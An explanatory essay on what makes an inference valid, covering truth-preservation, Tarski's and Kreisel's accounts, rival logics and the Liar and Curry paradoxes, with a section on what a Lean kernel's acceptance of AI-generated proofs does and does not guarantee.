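# What Makes an Inference Valid: Truth-Preservation, Its Alternatives and the Checking of AI Reasoning

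## Arguments, truth and the need for a test of validity

In logic, an argument is a set of premises together with a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises. An argument preserves truth if its conclusion is true supposing all its premises are. On the usual account, a valid argument necessarily preserves truth, which means that its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false.

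Defining validity as truth-preservation works for most purposes. Field (2015), in *What is Logical Validity?*, argues against this account but grants that it agrees closely with validity for what he calls "ordinary" sentences. It runs into trouble with sentences about the truth of sentences in the same language and, relatedly, with statements in a formal system about what that system can prove. Some philosophers respond by weakening the link between validity and truth, and others look for something else that a good argument preserves.

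The question of what makes an inference valid used to interest mostly philosophers and mathematical logicians. It now also matters in practice, because AI systems write arguments too long for anyone to read, and other programs accept or reject them.

### One argument in three versions

Here is a short argument, followed by two variations on it.

- All whales are mammals. All mammals breathe air. Therefore, all whales breathe air.
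- All sharks are mammals. All mammals breathe air. Therefore, all sharks breathe air.
- All whales breathe air. All mammals breathe air. Therefore, all whales are mammals.

The original argument is valid and all its premises are true, so its conclusion must be true too. Logicians call such an argument sound. Replacing whales with sharks makes a premise and the conclusion false, but the argument is still valid. Even someone who knows no zoology can see that if sharks were mammals and all mammals breathed air, then sharks would breathe air.

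The argument "all mammals breathe air, all whales breathe air, so all whales are mammals" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are true. The premises leave open whether whales are mammals, as substituting lizards for whales shows: all lizards breathe air, but lizards are not mammals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a similar pair of arguments. In the first, all popes reside at the Vatican and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The second has the same form but a false conclusion: all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. A true conclusion is therefore no evidence that the argument for it is valid. Nor is a flaw in an argument a reason to reject its conclusion, which may be true on other grounds.

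That encyclopedia entry also gives a mistaken example of a sound argument: all tigers are mammals, no mammals are creatures with scales, so no tigers are creatures with scales. The argument is valid, but it isn't sound, because pangolins are mammals and have scales. Checking the argument's validity would not reveal the false premise.

Substituting lizards for whales is a fair test because, on the dominant view, validity depends only on an argument's logical form, which is what remains after you replace words like "whales" with letters and keep words like "all" and "not". Some dispute this view because "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" seems to guarantee its conclusion, even though the pattern "x is F, therefore x is not G" is not valid in general. A common reply is to treat "no bachelors are married" as an unstated premise. Ordinary grammar also hides logical form. "The King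 and Queen are visiting dignitaries" can mean that the royal couple are paying dignitaries a visit or that they are the visiting dignitaries, and what follows from the sentence depends on which is meant.

Logicians avoid this problem by working in artificial languages whose grammar displays the form. A formal system consists of such a language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. The sentences you can derive are the system's theorems. The rules have to be mechanical because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there must always be a routine way to decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof in the system.

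The word "sound" has a second use here. A sound system is a formal system that proves only truths. (Some authors use a stricter definition. The closing note of *Validity and Soundness* calls a calculus sound only if its theorems are true under every admissible assignment of meanings, which suits pure logic better than arithmetic, where "1" and "+" have fixed meanings.) Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A consistent system never proves both a sentence and its negation, but it can prove falsehoods. For example, adding the axiom "0 = 1" to ordinary logic gives a consistent system, because nothing in logic alone prevents "0" and "1" from naming the same thing. But the system then proves "0 = 1", which is false when read as arithmetic.

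### What follows and what to infer

James Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* points out that if you think an argument's conclusion is false, you are committed to thinking that the argument is unsound: either a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow. So a valid argument doesn't force you to accept its conclusion, because you can reject a premise instead. Murzi and Carrara (2014), in *More reflections on consequence*, use this example: if the doorbell rings at 10:00am, then the postman is at the door; the doorbell rings at 10:00am; so the postman is at the door. Someone who knows the premises, and knows that the argument is valid, can come to know the conclusion by inferring it, which is a large part of why validity is useful. But suppose the doorbell rings at 10:00am and you find a neighbour at the door instead. The argument is still valid, and you should give up your belief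 that a ring at that time means the postman is there.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, used cases of this sort to distinguish arguments, which are fixed arrangements of sentences, from inferring, which is the act of changing one's beliefs by reasoning. Inferring involves dropping beliefs as well as adding them. Modus ponens, the pattern that leads from p and "if p then q" to q, holds without exception. The matching advice about belief, "if you believe p, and you believe that if p then q, then believe q", has plenty of exceptions. Sometimes q is absurd, and the sensible response is to drop p or the conditional.

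At other times q is acceptable, but there is no point in adding it. Harman worries about clutter, because minds are finite and someone who tried to store all the consequences of their beliefs would have no room for anything else. Harman allows that people believe many things implicitly, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, so the limit applies only to what they believe explicitly.

Logicians use "inference" both for the act of inferring and for the thing that is valid or invalid, which blurs the distinction between them. Field notes this ambiguity, credits Harman with pointing it out, and adds that "argument" is hardly better, since the exact term would be "pair consisting of a set of formulas and a formula." "Argument" will do here, provided it isn't taken to mean a dispute.

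Harman also discusses a Lewis Carroll story that shows the difference between the two. A tortoise accepts premises A and B but refuses to accept the conclusion Z. Achilles gets it to accept "if A and B then Z", but it still refuses Z. He then gets it to accept a longer conditional that includes the previous one, and so on without end. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it won't draw the conclusion unless it has a disposition to move from premises of a certain kind to a conclusion. Harman agrees with this but denies that it shows anything special about logic, since inference about any subject needs the same disposition. Similarly, a computer program that stores modus ponens as a sentence in its database will derive nothing from it until some procedure applies the rule.

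Harman was tempted by a stronger conclusion, that logic is a body of truths like physics, only more general, with no special role in reasoning. He didn't quite accept it, and others resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* reports the objection that his picture of logic was too narrow, since some formal theories do model the withdrawal of beliefs. How far validity constrains belief is disputed, but Harman's examples refute the simple rule that one ought to believe whatever one's beliefs imply, and the same entry treats the rule as untenable in that form. Learning that an argument with an absurd conclusion is valid therefore doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

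### Sentences about sentences

The usual account defines validity in terms of truth, which it treats as a property of sentences. Stating the account therefore requires names for sentences. The familiar way to name an expression is to put it in quotation marks, so that "snow" refers to the four-letter word rather than to the cold substance. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, stresses that this is not the only way. One could also name the sentence "snow is white" by describing its spelling, as the sentence of three words, the first of which consists of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters of the alphabet, and so on.

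A number can serve as a name too. The logician Kurt Gödel used this method in the 1930s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives a worked example. Assign a number to each symbol, say 1 to "0" and 5 to "=". The sentence "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into a single number, take the first three primes, raise each to the power of the matching entry, and multiply:

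2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

So 2430 is the name of "0 = 0". You can always recover an expression from its number, because every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. Given 18, for example, you factor it as 2¹ × 3², read off the exponents 1 and 2, and look up the symbols. If 2 stands for the stroke that means "the next number after", the expression is 0′, which means one in this notation.

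With names available, a language can contain a truth predicate: an expression "is true" that applies to names of sentences. Tarski separates two languages at this point. The object language is the one under discussion, and the metalanguage is the one in which the discussion takes place. In the example used by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, German is the object language and English the metalanguage, so that an English speaker can assert:

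"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The English speaker only names the German sentence on the left, and uses a translation of it on the right to talk about snow. The labels "object language" and "metalanguage" are relative. Discussing truth for English sentences makes English the object language and requires a further metalanguage. A metalanguage must have a name for every sentence of the object language and must also contain each of those sentences or a translation of it.

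The German example is one instance of a general pattern, which in the simplest case, where the metalanguage includes the object language, looks like this:

"A" is true if and only if A.

This is the truth schema, and it has one instance for each sentence A. Tarski treated each instance as a partial definition of truth, which settles what truth amounts to for one sentence, and he required any proper definition to imply them all. The instances carry no information about which sentences are true. The biconditional "'Snow is green' is true if and only if snow is green" is correct even though snow is not green. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same point with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. You can be certain of the schema's instance for that sentence without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

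The two levels stay separate when we use English to talk about German sentences. Gödel's numbering brings them together by assigning numbers to the sentences of arithmetic, so that a language for talking about numbers can also refer to its own sentences. If such a language also has a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate, and keeps the whole truth schema and ordinary logic, contradictions follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski's remedy was to define truth for a language only in an essentially stronger metalanguage.

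A machine can calculate whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another. However, Tarski reports that in all but the most elementary mathematical theories, the provable sentences are true but some true sentences have no proof in the theory.

### What a pass should guarantee

A program that checks reasoning can only test what it can compute, and in most interesting cases it can't compute whether a claim is true. It has to test something else, and people will want to draw conclusions when reasoning passes, so we should ask which conclusions the result justifies.

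Proof assistants are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it came as roughly 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, too many for anyone to read. The software's kernel accepted the proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the kernel is a small piece of the software that decides whether a proof passes by checking its logic for gaps.

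When the kernel accepts a proof, this is meant to guarantee that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. To conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is true, one also needs the axioms to be true and the formal statement to express the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes an announcement in which the Lean organisations certify that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

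A pass also covers only the argument that the kernel checked. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came as a written paper accompanied by Lean code. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the two and found that the code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but checking the code does not verify the argument in the paper.

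When written reasoning passes a check, it can be hard to tell whether its steps were judged to be true or to follow from earlier ones. Suppose one language model writes out a solution in English and a second model marks each step as right or wrong. The instruction "check this step" doesn't specify which of the two to check. In the argument that ends "all whales are mammals", the second model should pass the last line if it is checking for truth, but reject it if it is checking whether the line follows from the earlier ones.

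Some AI agents build on one another's results. Anthropic's agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that they proved about 30,300 separate theorems along the way, of which the final version uses 29,500. The startup Axiom Math has used agents to translate the Stacks Project, some 7,654 pages of interdependent mathematics, into Lean. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company aims to build a verified foundation that other AI agents can rely on.

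An agent that relies on such a library uses its theorems as premises, so after a pass it needs to be able to move from "'A' has a proof" to A itself. That move is safe if the proofs come from a sound system, but the agent may be unable to prove that the system is sound, especially if it reasons in that system itself. If a borrowed theorem implies something absurd, the agent again faces Harman's choice between accepting the absurdity and giving up a premise. Any proposed criterion of validity raises the same question of what someone who has seen only the pass may go on to believe.

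## Validity as truth-preservation in every possible case

On the usual account, a valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. On one reading of "cannot", this counts too many arguments as valid. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H₂O. If they are right, "the cup contains water, so the cup contains H₂O" cannot lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* points out, discovering this took empirical investigation, which we don't expect to need to discover that an argument is valid.

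According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, Tarski took the common concept of consequence to be modal, formal and a priori. On this concept, a valid argument necessarily preserves truth, does so because of its form, and can be recognised as doing so without consulting experience. The argument about water meets only the first requirement.

### Logical form and logical words

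The argument "Ann is a father, so Ann is a parent" is like the earlier one that Juan is a bachelor and therefore not married. We can assess both without experiments, but their form alone doesn't guarantee their conclusions. Logicians call such arguments materially valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premise because of what words like "father" and "parent" mean.

Formal validity can be defined in terms of patterns. An argument is formally valid if it fits a pattern whose instances all preserve truth and whose only fixed words are what logicians call logical constants. The usual list of these includes "and", "or", "not", "if", "all", "some" and "is identical to". Without this restriction on words, arguments of the form "x is a father, so x is a parent" would count as formally valid, because they all preserve truth.

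Which arguments are valid depends on which words are on the list of logical words. Murzi and Carrara note that if "and" is left off, "A and B, so A" is no longer valid in virtue of its form. They also give the philosopher John Etchemendy's example of a list that is too long. Suppose "president of the US" and "man" count as logical words. Then "if Leslie was a president of the US, then Leslie was a man" becomes a logical truth, because it is true whoever "Leslie" refers to.

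In 1936 Tarski left open whether there was a correct list of logical words. He later proposed, as Williamson (2022) recounts in *Is Logic about Validity?*, that a word is logical if what it applies to stays the same however you shuffle the individuals in the world. Identity passes this test because after any shuffle each thing is still identical only to itself. "Mother of" fails because a shuffle can put a stranger in the mother's place. Field, in *What is Logical Validity?*, suggests that we may not need a single list. We could call an argument valid relative to a choice of logical words, so that it might be valid given "all" and "some" but not given "and", "or" and "not" alone.

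Williamson doubts that people outside logic have any concept of formal validity. They would count "this is scarlet, so this is red" as good reasoning, and have never needed a stricter standard. But the stricter standard has a practical advantage because you can apply it without knowing anything about the subject.

### Checking every case

If an argument's only logical words are ones like "and", "or" and "not", you can check its validity by going through all the cases. In the two arguments below, "or" allows both options to be true.

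- The pump is broken or the valve is broken. The pump is not broken. Therefore, the valve is broken.
- The pump is broken or the valve is broken. The pump is broken. Therefore, the valve is not broken.

Write A for "the pump is broken" and B for "the valve is broken". Each can be true (T) or false (F), which gives four cases:

| A | B | A or B | not A | not B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | T | T | F | F |
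| T | F | T | F | T |
| F | T | T | T | F |
| F | F | F | T | T |

The argument from "A or B" and "not A" to B is called disjunctive syllogism. Both premises are true only in the third row, where B is also true. No row has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is valid.

The other argument goes from "A or B" and A to "not B". Both premises are true in the top two rows, but in the top row, where the pump and the valve are both broken, "not B" is false. That row is a counterexample, so the argument is invalid.

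A truth table for an argument with n sentence letters has 2ⁿ rows, so 20 letters require more than a million. Checking every row is slow, but it always gives an answer. This method doesn't work for "all" and "some", because the letters in "all F are G" can stand for any collections of things, and no finite table can list them all.

### Tarski's definition

Tarski's 1936 definition covers these sentences too. In Williamson's account of the procedure, we replace each non-logical word with a variable, using the same variable wherever the word recurs. The argument about whales becomes "all F are G, all G are H, so all F are H". We then assign values to the variables, for instance letting F stand for the lizards. An assignment that makes a sentence true is a model of that sentence. The conclusion follows logically from the premises if every model of the premises is also a model of the conclusion.

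Replacing words with other words, as in the earlier test with lizards, can miss a counterexample because a language might have no word for the things that would supply it. Tarski didn't want an argument to stop being valid just because the language had gained some vocabulary.

Modern logicians use a slightly different notion of a model. Theirs also has a domain, a non-empty set of things that "all" and "some" range over. The following argument shows how such a model works:

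- Nobody is taller than themselves. If one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. Therefore, there is somebody who is not taller than anybody.

In any finite group the conclusion is true. If you start with anyone and keep moving to someone shorter, you can never return to a person you have left, so you eventually reach somebody who is not taller than anybody. But the conclusion can be false if the domain is the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "is taller than" means "is less than". The premises are still true, since no number is less than itself, and if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. The conclusion is false because every number is less than some other number. The argument is therefore invalid, even though no finite group is a counterexample.

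Tarski's 1936 models had no domains, and "all" always meant absolutely everything. The sentence "there are at least two things" contains only logical words, on the usual list, so it has nothing to reinterpret and the 1936 definition counts it as logically true simply because it is true. The modern definition doesn't, because the sentence is false in a domain with one member. Many philosophers prefer the modern result. Williamson finds their reasons unpersuasive, and points out that if elementary set theory is necessary, then there are necessarily at least two things: the empty set and the set that contains it.

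Dogramaci (2015), in *Why Is a Valid Inference a Good Inference?*, asks why reinterpretation should matter to someone who is reasoning. Suppose you believe that LA lost and that NY won if LA lost, and you infer that NY won. The argument is valid by the standard definition, which guarantees that you would not have gone from truth to falsehood even if "LA lost" had meant that pigs fly. But you knew what you meant, so it is hard to see how this guarantee helps you. It is more useful to a program that works on the symbols alone, because such a program has no access to what the words mean and can certify only arguments that preserve truth on every interpretation.

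### Etchemendy's objection

In 1990 Etchemendy argued that an argument can preserve truth in every model without preserving it necessarily. His reasoning depends on what models are supposed to be.

On one interpretation, a model gives the words new meanings and leaves the world as it is. Which arguments are valid then depends on what the world happens to contain. If there were only finitely many things, the argument about heights would become valid, because its counterexample needs an endless series of numbers. Etchemendy uses sentences such as "there are fewer than n + 1 things", which would be a logical truth if the universe contained exactly n things. But logic shouldn't depend on how many things there are. You could add the assumption that there are infinitely many, but Etchemendy replies that this isn't a truth of logic, so the definition would still rely on facts from outside logic.

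Alternatively, a model might describe a way the world could have been, while the words keep their meanings. This restores necessity, but validity no longer depends on form alone, since "Ann is a father, so Ann is a parent" now counts as valid. Another problem is that a model's domain is a set, and no set contains all sets. If the actual world contains all sets, it is too big to be a model. The definition therefore doesn't rule out an argument that preserves truth in every model but has true premises and a false conclusion in the actual world.

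The obvious repair is to combine the two requirements, so that an argument is valid if it necessarily preserves truth however we reinterpret its non-logical words. Murzi and Carrara attribute versions of this definition to Hanson and Shapiro. The argument about heights is then invalid even in a finite universe, because the universe could have been infinite. This seems a good answer to the objection about finite universes, but it puts an unexplained "necessarily" back into the definition, and Tarski's version was attractive partly because it avoided that.

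Whether Tarski failed also depends on what he was trying to define. *What is Tarski's common concept of consequence?* (2006) argues that he meant the notion of consequence used in axiomatic mathematics, which is more precise than a general one.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that the problem about size is harmless in first-order logic, where "all" and "some" range over things but not over sets or properties of those things. An argument is intuitively valid, as the term is used here, if it preserves truth in every structure, including structures too big to be sets. Stated for arguments, his reasoning is as follows.

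1. If an argument is provable by the usual rules, it is intuitively valid. Each rule preserves truth in every structure, and so does a chain of such rules.
2. If an argument is intuitively valid, it preserves truth in all models, because models are structures.
3. If an argument preserves truth in all models, it is provable. This is the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929.

These implications form a circle, so an argument that is provable, intuitively valid or truth-preserving in all models is all three. If a first-order argument fails in some structure that is too big to be a set, it also fails in an ordinary model.

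Only the third step is a theorem. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, explain that Kreisel treated the first step as something like an axiom about validity. He supported it by observing that logicians recognised Frege's rules as valid when nobody was using a definition like Tarski's, so they must already have had some grasp of validity.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version that avoids asking how big a structure can be. An argument that fails when you interpret it as being about the whole numbers is surely not valid, and the proof of the completeness theorem shows that an argument with no such failure is provable. So the numbers that refuted the argument about heights can refute any invalid first-order argument. (If the argument uses "is identical to", you may need a finite domain instead.)

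Smith also thinks people overrate the result, and criticises Field for presenting it as being about the intuitive notion of validity. The argument "it is raining and it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese" is valid by Tarski's definition, because no model makes the premise true and so none makes the premise true and the conclusion false. Many people balk at this because the premise has nothing to do with the moon. According to Smith, our untutored ideas don't settle such cases. Kreisel's argument applies only after we have decided that validity means having no counterexample in any structure. That seems right, and it makes the conclusion more modest, namely that once we have made that decision, we don't also need to decide which structures to admit.

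The third step also requires an assumption about which sets exist, as Eastaugh (2026) points out in *From foundations to applications*. It relies on the completeness theorem, which is false if the only sets are those that a computer program could compute. Over a weak system that guarantees only computable sets, the theorem is equivalent to the principle that every infinite tree that branches at most two ways at each point contains an infinite path. Some of these trees are computable but have no computable infinite path. Anyone who accepts Kreisel's argument therefore has to accept sets that no program can compute. This is a small assumption by the standards of ordinary mathematics, but it is about which sets exist rather than about validity.

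If the argument works, a program can confirm any valid first-order inference by generating the proofs of first-order logic one after another until it finds a proof of that inference. If the inference is invalid, though, the search may never stop, and Church's theorem rules out any general method for deciding which inferences are valid.

Kreisel's argument doesn't extend to second-order logic, where "all" and "some" can also range over sets of things in the domain. Second-order logic has no completeness theorem on its standard interpretation, so the third step of the argument is missing. Etchemendy thinks the definition does go wrong for second-order logic. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. But there are second-order sentences corresponding to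 the hypothesis and to its negation, and one of the two is true in every standard model, so by the definition it would be a logical truth. Murzi and Carrara reply that the standard interpretation of second-order logic may be at fault. If second-order logic is instead interpreted as first-order logic with several kinds of variable, the completeness theorem holds.

### What rival logicians disagree about

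Field argues that even if Tarski's definition picks out the right arguments, it doesn't tell us what "valid" means, because people can agree about models and disagree about validity. Some logicians reject disjunctive syllogism, usually because they want a logic that can tolerate contradictions. They agree that the argument passes the truth-table test above, but conclude that the test passes some invalid arguments. Their position plainly isn't self-contradictory, but it would be if "valid" simply meant "passes the truth-table test".

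These logicians can't settle the matter with their own definition either. One of their systems has three values, T, U and F, and counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is never F when none of its premises is F. "Not A" is U whenever A is, and "A or B" takes the higher of the values of A and B, where T is highest and F lowest. If A is U and B is F, then "A or B" and "not A" are both U, so neither premise is F, but the conclusion B is. Disjunctive syllogism is therefore invalid in this system. A defender of classical logic can accept this calculation and still believe that disjunctive syllogism is valid. Defining validity as provability has the same problem, since people can agree on what a set of rules proves but disagree about whether the rules are good.

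Kreisel's argument can't resolve such a dispute, because its first step assumes that the classical rules are valid. Dean and Kurokawa quote Stephen Read's remark that the argument works for any logic you believe in, as long as that logic has a completeness theorem. So logicians who accept different logics can each show that their models match their own idea of validity.

Field still thinks a model theory is a good way to explain to an opponent exactly which arguments you accept, because you both get the same results when you calculate with it. Saying that you accept the arguments that necessarily preserve truth would convey almost nothing, since you disagree about which ones those are.

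Field considers the suggestion that rival logicians disagree about which arguments preserve truth by logical necessity, and calls it "a good first stab". The necessity has to be logical, because otherwise the argument about water would count as valid. But a logically necessary sentence is just one that follows validly from no premises, so the definition would explain validity in terms of a special case of validity.

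Field sharpens the worry with "A or not A", which some logicians hold is not valid in general. By the proposed definition, they are claiming that some sentences of this form are not logically necessary. Ordinarily, if something isn't necessary, there is a possible situation in which it fails. But if "A or not A" failed in some situation, "not (A or not A)" would hold there. Almost any logic lets us infer "not A" from this, and then "A or not A" from "not A", which is a contradiction. These logicians therefore have to say that the sentence isn't necessary even though it fails in no possible situation. Field thinks they should say this, but that "necessary" then no longer expresses anything we understand independently of logical truth.

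A defender of the definition could accept this and say that validity and logical necessity have to be understood together. Field is willing to set the worry aside because he has a further objection, that the definition wrongly classifies some arguments as valid or invalid when they involve certain sentences about their own truth.

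## What goes wrong when a language talks about its own truth

The simplest sentence to cause trouble denies its own truth. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The truth schema's instance for L leads to a contradiction:

1. "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true. (Truth schema)
2. L is true if and only if L is not true. (From 1, because L is the sentence "L is not true")
3. L is true or L is not true. (Excluded middle, the principle that A or not A)
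4. If L is true, then L is also not true. (From 2)
5. If L is not true, then L is also true. (From 2)
6. L is both true and not true. (From 3, 4 and 5)

Philosophers call this the Liar paradox. In classical logic, the contradiction entails every sentence. Since L is true, it follows that L is true or 0 = 1. But L is also not true, so by disjunctive syllogism 0 = 1. The same argument works with any other sentence in place of "0 = 1".

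The common first response to L, that it is neither true nor false, doesn't resolve the paradox. A sentence that is neither true nor false isn't true, and that is all L says about itself, so L would be true. The response does work for "This sentence is false", because if that sentence is neither true nor false, it isn't false, and no contradiction follows. Giving up excluded middle isn't enough either, because the contradiction can be derived without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains. If L is true, then it is not true, which is a contradiction, so L is not true. But that is what L says, so L is true.

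### Tarski's theorem

Arithmetic can produce self-referential sentences without any special act of naming, so the fault does not lie in letting "L" name a sentence that contains "L".

Take a formula with a gap in it, such as "x is even". Like any expression, it has a Gödel number. Fill the gap with that number and you get a sentence, which we can call the formula's diagonal. If "x is even" has the number 5,000, its diagonal is "5,000 is even". Working out the number of the diagonal from the number of the formula is a routine calculation, so the language of arithmetic can express it. Now suppose that the language also has a truth predicate, and consider this formula:

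The diagonal of formula number x is not true.

It has a number too, say d. Its diagonal is:

The diagonal of formula number d is not true.

This sentence is itself the diagonal of formula number d, so it denies its own truth, even though it mentions only a number.

Tarski's undefinability theorem applies this construction to any consistent formal theory that uses classical logic and includes enough arithmetic to carry it out. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication, is enough. The language of such a theory contains no formula True(x) for which the theory proves every instance of the truth schema. If there were such a formula, the theory could prove line 2 above for the sentence just built, and the contradiction would follow. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Tarski* contains a version of this proof for the proof assistant Isabelle.

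The theorem also has a version about truth instead of provability: no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. But for any formal system, some formula does pick out the Gödel numbers of its theorems. So the theorems can't be exactly the true sentences, and a sound system must leave some truths unproved. This is why Tarski, in *Truth and Proof*, describes the Liar as reappearing in formal languages as an argument that not all true sentences can be proved.

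The theorem makes it hard even to state that valid arguments preserve truth. As Field (2009) points out in *What is the Normative Role of Logic?*, standard mathematical theories have no general truth predicate, so they can't express this claim. Tarski's definition of validity avoids this problem by using truth in a model, which these theories can define. But truth in a model differs from truth, because no model contains every set.

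English seems to have a general truth predicate. You can say "everything she told me was true" without first checking whether she used the word "true". Philosophers who want a consistent theory of such a predicate have to weaken either the truth schema or classical logic. Field argues that both options lead to difficulty if they also define validity as truth-preservation.

### Curry's paradox

Field's main example is a paradox that takes its name from the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version of it in 1942. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then 0 = 1". We can now prove that 0 = 1:

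1. K is true. (Supposition)
2. If K is true, then 0 = 1. (From 1, by the truth schema, because this conditional is K)
3. 0 = 1. (From 1 and 2, by modus ponens and contraction)
4. If K is true, then 0 = 1. (From 1 to 3, by conditional proof)
5. K is true. (From 4, by the truth schema)
6. 0 = 1. (From 4 and 5, by modus ponens)

Lines 2 and 4 are the same sentence, but line 2 depends on the supposition that K is true and line 4 doesn't. The rule of conditional proof removes the supposition. Once we have derived 0 = 1 from "K is true", the rule lets us assert that if K is true, then 0 = 1.

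Contraction is easy to miss. Line 3 uses the supposition twice, once directly and once to get line 2, and contraction lets us count the two uses as one. If we had to count both, conditional proof would give us only "if K is true, then if K is true, then 0 = 1". That isn't K, so we couldn't go on to line 5.

The proof doesn't depend on the equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) gives the example of a friend who remarks that if this very remark is true, time is infinite. The same six lines then prove that time is infinite. Time may be infinite, but the friend's remark can't establish that it is.

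The proof also makes no use of "not", whereas many proposed solutions to the Liar change the logic of negation. Some philosophers reject excluded middle. Others accept that L is both true and not true, but deny that everything follows from a contradiction. Neither change affects any of the six lines. Peter Geach and Martin Löb were the first to build the paradox from truth alone, in 1955. Geach concluded that "a queer sort of negation" would not solve it, and that anyone who keeps the naive view of truth has to change the rules for "if".

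Field reports in *What is Logical Validity?* that, on many theories of truth, the only fault in the proof is the use of conditional proof at line 4, and he agrees. On this view, 0 = 1 follows from K, but we may not assert the conditional "if K is true, then 0 = 1".

A logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz shows how this could be coherent. Each sentence has the value 1, ½ or 0, and "A is true" has the same value as A. "If A then B" has the value 1 if B's value is at least as high as A's. Otherwise, its value is 1 minus the difference between the two values. An argument is valid if its conclusion has the value 1 whenever all its premises do. Suppose K has the value v. Since "0 = 1" has the value 0, the conditional "if K is true, then 0 = 1" has the value 1 − v. But this conditional is K, so v = 1 − v and v is ½. The argument from K to 0 = 1 is then valid, because K never has the value 1. But the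 conditional has only the value ½, so we can't assert it.

This three-valued logic is too simple to be a general solution. Let M be the sentence "if M is true, then if M is true, then 0 = 1". The same calculation gives v = 2 − 2v, so M would need the value ⅔, which this logic doesn't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moh Shaw-Kwei noticed in 1954 that the paradox returns in this way. Field and others have since developed more elaborate conditionals, but the three-valued version already shows that one can accept an argument without accepting the matching conditional.

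### An argument one can use but not call valid

A theorist who blames conditional proof accepts lines 1 to 3, so they think the reasoning from K to 0 = 1 is good. That reasoning is how they know that they mustn't accept K.

Now suppose they also define a valid argument as one that necessarily preserves truth. If they call the argument from K to 0 = 1 valid, they are committed to this:

If K is true, then "0 = 1" is true.

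By the truth schema, "'0 = 1' is true" amounts to 0 = 1. So they are committed to "if K is true, then 0 = 1", which is K itself. They don't object to lines 5 and 6, so they would have to conclude that 0 = 1. To avoid this, they must refuse to call the argument valid, even though they accept and rely on it.

They could respond by using "valid" in this restricted way, as a technical term. Field answers in *What is the Normative Role of Logic?* that nothing stops them, but the word will then no longer pick out the arguments they consider good. I find it hard to see what purpose a definition of validity has other than picking out good arguments.

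The definition seems obviously right partly because of a short argument that Field reconstructs, but that argument combines the truth schema with conditional proof, which are among the rules that led to 0 = 1. It starts by supposing that the argument from A to B is valid. By the truth schema, the argument from "A is true" to "B is true" is then valid too. By conditional proof, so is the sentence "if A is true, then B is true". A valid sentence is a necessary truth, so the argument from A to B necessarily preserves truth.

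Field holds that every solution to Curry's paradox undermines some step of this reasoning. Murzi and Shapiro disagree. They argue that the case against truth-preservation fails if we restrict contraction instead, provided we are careful about what it means for several premises to be true together. So Field's example works only against theorists who accept line 3 of Curry's proof.

### Theorists who believe in truth-value gaps

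Other theorists keep conditional proof but deny that we can always move from A to "A is true". They hold that L is neither true nor false, and so they assert that L is not true. But "L is not true" is L, so they assert L while holding that it isn't true. As Field notes in *What is Logical Validity?*, this is already odd, because it means we should believe some things that aren't true. Defining validity as truth-preservation makes matters worse in two ways.

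These theorists treat "L is not true" as something like a theorem, provable from no premises. An argument with no premises necessarily preserves truth only if its conclusion is necessarily true. On their view this conclusion isn't true, so they have to call their own proof invalid.

They also have to call a bad argument valid:

- L is not true. Therefore, "L is not true" is true.

Gap theorists of the kind Field has in mind accept the premise and reject the conclusion, so they can't think that this is a good argument. But they also accept that whenever a sentence A is true, the sentence "A is true" is also true. This makes the argument valid by the definition, which requires only that the premise can't be true unless the conclusion is also true. The definition covers only cases in which the premise is true, and these theorists accept the premise without thinking it is true.

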